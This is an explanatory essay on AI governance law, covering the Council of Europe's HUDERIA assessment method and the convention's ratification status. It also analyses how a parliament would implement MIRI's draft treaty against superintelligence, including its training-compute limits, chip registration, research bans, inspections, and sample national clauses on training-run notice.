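In November 2024, the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA (Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Risk and Impact Assessment), an optional method for the risk assessments. Like the OPCW's kit, HUDERIA is guidance that helps a state meet a binding duty, but it contains an assessment procedure rather than sample clauses.

Under HUDERIA, a city that wants to use an AI system to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks, for example, would start with a context-based risk analysis. Officials would look at where the system will operate, how the developer built it and whose rights it could affect, and decide whether it needs a fuller assessment. They would then consult the people affected, here claimants and the staff who handle claims.

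The officials then assess each possible harm by estimating how serious it would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely it is. If the system wrongly flags 400 people out of 60,000, a letter asking for another payslip is easy to put right, but stopping their rent money for two months may not be. Finally, the officials write a mitigation plan, which might require a human decision before any payment stops and give claimants a quick way to appeal. They repeat the work when the system or its use changes.

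Like the quality assessments in the CIS draft, HUDERIA suits single-purpose systems better than general-purpose models, whose developers don't know most of the contexts in which people will use them. It also sets no passing score, so two governments could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same fraud-detection system. A legislature that made HUDERIA compulsory would still have to decide who can stop a project and on what grounds.

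### One ratification out of five

The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, after Albania signed, and the Dutch Treaty Database listed the same number in October. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, five are non-member countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and the last is the EU. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026.

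According to LexBlog, five signatories must ratify the convention, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, and it then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU counts toward the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. None of the EU's own members has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Even if four more ratifications arrived before the end of October 2026, the convention could not take effect until 1 February 2027.

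*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, discusses the delay in ratification, drawing on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. A minister can sign the treaty alone, whereas ratification may need a vote in parliament, a legal review and new national rules. The article also suggests a more political reason for the delay. Once the treaty is in force, the Conference of the Parties can start to interpret it and monitor what governments do. Its common expectations could become awkward for a government that had signed mainly to show support, even though the Conference will not be a court and can't impose sanctions.

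Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works as a signal. Signatories can already claim credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty, and its wording is broad enough that signing commits them to no particular change at home. Until they ratify, their one obligation is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which would hardly require any of them to pass a law.

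### What MIRI's draft would require of legislatures

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement of fifteen articles, each with a commentary, to form a coalition led by the United States and China. They admit that the political will for it does not exist. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an undated earlier or parallel version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law". No government has taken up either text, but the articles are specific enough to show what a strict AI treaty would require of a national parliament.

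**Training limits.** Each party would have to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above this limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Before a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition's technical body would have to receive a report, the training code and supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

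**Chip registration.** Every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Parties have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register with locations and serial numbers. They update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. If the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, the arithmetic is

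16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second,

10²² FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second) = 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or about 7.3 days.

Someone with an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore reach the reporting threshold in a week, but would need about two years to reach the prohibition threshold.

**Research restrictions.** Parties must ban some research and monitor other research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Examples include work on better training methods for general-purpose models and on more efficient AI chips. The coalition would decide which research to ban and could revise the list. Research on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

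**Penalties.** The draft treaty requires each party to create or choose a national agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the banned areas, tells them where the limits are and imposes penalties strong enough to deter violations. This requirement covers only restricted research. The draft also obliges parties to prohibit oversized training runs but doesn't expressly require a penalty for them, so a careful legislature would have to add one.

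Parties accept continuous monitoring of declared chip facilities and must open any other suspected site to inspection within 24 hours of a decision by the coalition's Executive Council. They must also protect whistleblowers, cancel contract terms that would silence them and offer them asylum. Most countries need legislation to do all of this, since police and foreign officials can't normally enter a private building at a treaty body's request.

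The inspection article has a serious flaw because it lets the United States and China each veto an inspection of their own territory. They are at first the only members of the Executive Council, which can order an inspection of a suspected site only by consensus. The council in *If Anyone Builds It* has 15 members and decides by majority, which avoids this problem but gives the two leading AI powers less reason to join. The paper's alternative is to let each of them use its own intelligence services, with a promise from the other not to interfere. That may detect a large secret data centre, but it won't get inspectors inside.

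### What a state could enact alone

A parliament could pass nearly all of these prohibitions tomorrow, but many of them would achieve little by themselves.

| Subject | What a state can do alone | What depends on other states |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Ban or license large runs at home | Stopping the same run in another country |
| Chip registration | Require owners to register and sellers to keep records | Knowing that a rival has declared all its chips |
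| Research restrictions | End public funding, ban some work at home | Stopping publication of the same method elsewhere |
| Penalties | Create the agency and the offences | Evidence and suspects in other countries |
| Inspection | Inspect domestic sites, protect whistleblowers | Access to foreign sites |

Chip registration is probably the most useful measure for a state acting alone. Even without a ban, a government that knew where its large clusters were could respond faster to an accident or a theft. Companies already have the information, and Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find most large data centres easily from sales records, electricity use and satellite images. Moving the chips is more contentious. The US Constitution would require compensation if a law took chips from their owners for this purpose, though the draft lets owners keep their chips and use them remotely.

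Training limits depend on the research restrictions as well as on other states. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what now takes 10²⁴, because

3^4.2 ≈ 100.

As training methods improve, a training run too small to need reporting could produce a model that the agreement was meant to prohibit. A country that banned large runs but let everyone publish better methods would have to keep lowering its threshold until it covered equipment that ordinary people own.

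Yet the research ban is the hardest part to turn into national law, because a researcher can't tell from the phrase "materially advance" toward superintelligence whether her work is a crime. The coalition's list would help if the national agency published it and allowed some time before changes took effect. In the United States, the ban could also conflict with the right to free speech. Scher and colleagues point to the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in private. The government defended that rule in court in 1979, when a magazine wanted to explain how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional. A ban on publishing machine learning methods would probably raise the same constitutional question.

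National drafters should also be careful with the agreement's definition of an attempt to build superintelligence, which includes unauthorised development above its limits. This prevents arguments between governments about motives, but in a criminal trial it would presume that a student who exceeded a limit by miscounting FLOP intended to build superintelligence. An implementing act could avoid this by making the unauthorised run the offence and reserving heavier sentences for people who intended to build superintelligence.

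### Treaty kits and national model laws compared

Neither AI treaty has an implementation kit with sample clauses. Such a kit would differ from a national model law in almost every clause.

| Question | Treaty implementation kit | National model law |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the duty to legislate come from? | The treaty, for states that have joined | There is none |
| What may a state change? | Whatever the treaty leaves open, such as institutions and sentences | Anything |
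| When is the law complete? | When it covers every duty in the treaty | Whenever the legislature is satisfied |
| Who reviews it from outside? | A treaty body or the other parties | Often nobody |
| Where does it apply? | Places under the state's control, and sometimes its nationals abroad | Usually the state's territory and market |
| Who updates it? | The parties or their treaty body, and national law must follow | Each legislature or agency |
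| What does it cost to move first? | Less, if duties begin for everyone together | The first state bears the cost alone |

The last two rows matter most for frontier AI. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a training threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would need the Executive Council's approval to continue beyond 30 days. A parliament with the old figure in its statute might not meet in that time. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have been slow to adopt even a routine change to its lists. An AI treaty with emergency powers could work only if national law adopted the treaty's figure automatically, which some constitutions may not allow for a criminal offence.

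A treaty reduces the disadvantage of moving first only if enough states must join before it takes effect. The Council of Europe's treaty requires five, none of which has to be home to a frontier developer. MIRI's draft requires both the United States and China, so neither would have to stop while the other continued. The draft mentions no minimum number of other parties. The plan is to offer them access to chips if they join, and to use sanctions if that fails.

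The table describes a treaty with precise duties. The Council of Europe's convention is less precise, because the phrase "other appropriate measures" leaves a government almost as free as a model law would. An implementation kit for the convention would therefore have to offer several options for the clause on private companies, as an UNCITRAL legislative guide does, because no single clause would be the correct one. UNCITRAL's treaty and model law on electronic commerce also share much of their content, so a drafter learns less from the legal form than from the wording. Unlike a model law, the convention obliges governments to take some action and report on it to other governments.

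### One duty in two clauses

The duty to tell an authority about a large training run is a good test, because a state might want it with or without a treaty. In a national model law, the clause could look like this:

> *Notice of a large training run*
>
> (1) A developer must notify [the designated authority] at least [14] [30] days before starting a training run in [this State] that it expects to exceed [10²⁵] [10²⁶] FLOP.
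>
> (2) The notice must state the developer's name, the expected computation and the planned dates. [It must also summarise the developer's safety precautions.]
>
> (3) The developer may start the run when the notice period ends.
>
> (4) [The authority may change the figure in subsection (1) by regulation.]
>
> (5) A developer that breaks subsection (1) is liable to a civil penalty of up to [amount].
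>
> (6) [A copy of a notice given under another state's equivalent law satisfies this section.]

An act to carry out MIRI's agreement would need something closer to this:

> *Approval of a monitored training run*
>
> (1) No person may start a training run above the Monitored Threshold until the National Authority confirms in writing that the inspectors named in Article IV of the Agreement have approved it.
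>
> (2) The person must apply to the National Authority at least [60] days before the planned start, and must supply the training code, supervised access to the training data, an estimate of the total computation and any other information that Article IV requires.
>
> (3) The National Authority must report the run to the Coalition Technical Body before the run starts.
>
> (4) "Monitored Threshold" means the figure in force under the Agreement on the day the run starts. The National Authority must publish every change to that figure immediately.
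>
> (5) This section applies in every place under the State's jurisdiction [and to its nationals everywhere].
>
> (6) A person who intentionally or recklessly breaks subsection (1) commits an offence punishable by [a term of imprisonment] [a fine] [or both].

The most important difference is that the model clause requires only notice, while MIRI's agreement requires approval. Under the model clause, a developer can start the run after 30 days even if the authority never reads the notice. A state that allowed this under MIRI's agreement would break the treaty. *If Anyone Builds It* treats 30 days without an answer as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. A kit for that version could restore the waiting period.

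The model clause lets the legislature choose the threshold, while the treaty clause has to use the one set under the agreement. A university group that trains a translation model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP would not have to notify anyone under either of the bracketed figures in the model law. Under the agreement, it would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, wherever in the coalition it was, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work. The legislature can't raise the threshold to spare its universities, and it accepts that officials abroad may lower it later. A fair act might add a rule, with the technical body's agreement, for runs already in progress when the threshold changes.

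A government using the model clause can limit the notice to the information it needs. MIRI's list includes code and data, which may contain trade secrets or patients' records, so the rest of the act would need rules on who can see them. The draft agreement helps by requiring supervised access and forbidding inspectors to take the data away.

The treaty clause also has a subsection requiring the National Authority to pass on the developer's report. A model law doesn't need this subsection, because the report only has to reach the national office. Without it in the implementing act, the state could break its promise to the coalition even if the developer fully obeyed the law.

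The model clause covers only a run on the state's own territory, so a developer could rent computers in another country and owe no notice. The treaty clause covers every place under the state's jurisdiction, as the agreement does. The bracketed text on nationals goes further than MIRI's draft, which has no equivalent of the chemical treaty's rule on citizens abroad. Some states might want that text anyway, to stop an engineer from moving to a country outside the coalition and continuing there.

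Both versions leave the punishment blank, for different reasons. The model clause suggests a civil penalty because a late notice has not yet harmed anyone, and a legislature can choose a different remedy. The treaty clause uses a criminal offence because starting a run without approval defeats the purpose of the agreement, but courts and sentences vary too much between countries for negotiators to set the length of a prison sentence. The 60-day period is in brackets because the agreement requires only that the report come before the run.

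Finally, the model clause lets a state accept a notice given under another state's law, so the developer doesn't have to file a second one. The treaty clause instead requires each party to make its own report, and accepting a report made only to a country outside the agreement would defeat the purpose of the monitoring.

### National laws first, or a treaty first?

The best evidence for starting with national laws is the convention's one ratification, by the EU. The EU had already passed its AI Act, so its declaration could name the Act as its means of applying the treaty to private companies. One case can't show that other governments are waiting to ratify because they lack such laws. But the history of the chemical weapons treaty is also consistent with passing laws first, since many states joined it without implementing legislation and some still have none.

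No country could be sure of drafting a law, passing it and registering every chip cluster within the 120 days that MIRI's timetable allows after the treaty starts, so a responsible government would need the statute ready before it joined. Negotiators also need information that governments collect through national laws. Scher and colleagues suggest proceeding in stages, with the United States and China telling each other about major training runs at an early stage. Neither government can do that reliably unless companies are required to report those runs to it.

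Waiting for a treaty would also delay national laws that are useful without one. A law that requires incident reports or protects whistleblowers helps the public in the country that passes it, whatever other countries do, so it would be a mistake for a parliament to postpone such a law until the United States and China agree.

The case for negotiating a treaty before passing a national law is much stronger when the law is a ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. These are rough estimates from late 2025, and the gaps may have changed. The case doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because a country that was alone in banning superintelligence would give up the industry and still face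 the danger from abroad.

National laws can also make a treaty harder to reach. California and the EU already use thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and companies, auditors and regulators have adapted to each. Every new statute gives more people a reason to defend its definitions in negotiations. This drawback is probably small compared with the benefits of the experience governments gain from national laws, since they can change a threshold more easily than they can build an inspectorate from nothing.

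Whether a country should legislate before a treaty is agreed should depend on the duty. Requirements for notices, chip registers, incident reports and whistleblower protection are worth enacting now, preferably with definitions that other countries share. A ban on large training runs or on research needs other states to act at about the same time. The British bill on superintelligence is meant to bring about both a domestic ban and a worldwide one, but the domestic ban would start whether or not ministers secured the worldwide one.

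A legislature could instead pass the ban but delay its start, for example by providing that its training limit takes effect only once named countries have equivalent limits in force. Treaties already use similar conditions. The Council of Europe's convention binds nobody until five signatories have ratified it. A delayed ban would show other governments a finished law without immediately burdening the country's developers. Somebody would still have to decide whether the foreign limits were being enforced, and a government acting alone has no right to send inspectors to check.
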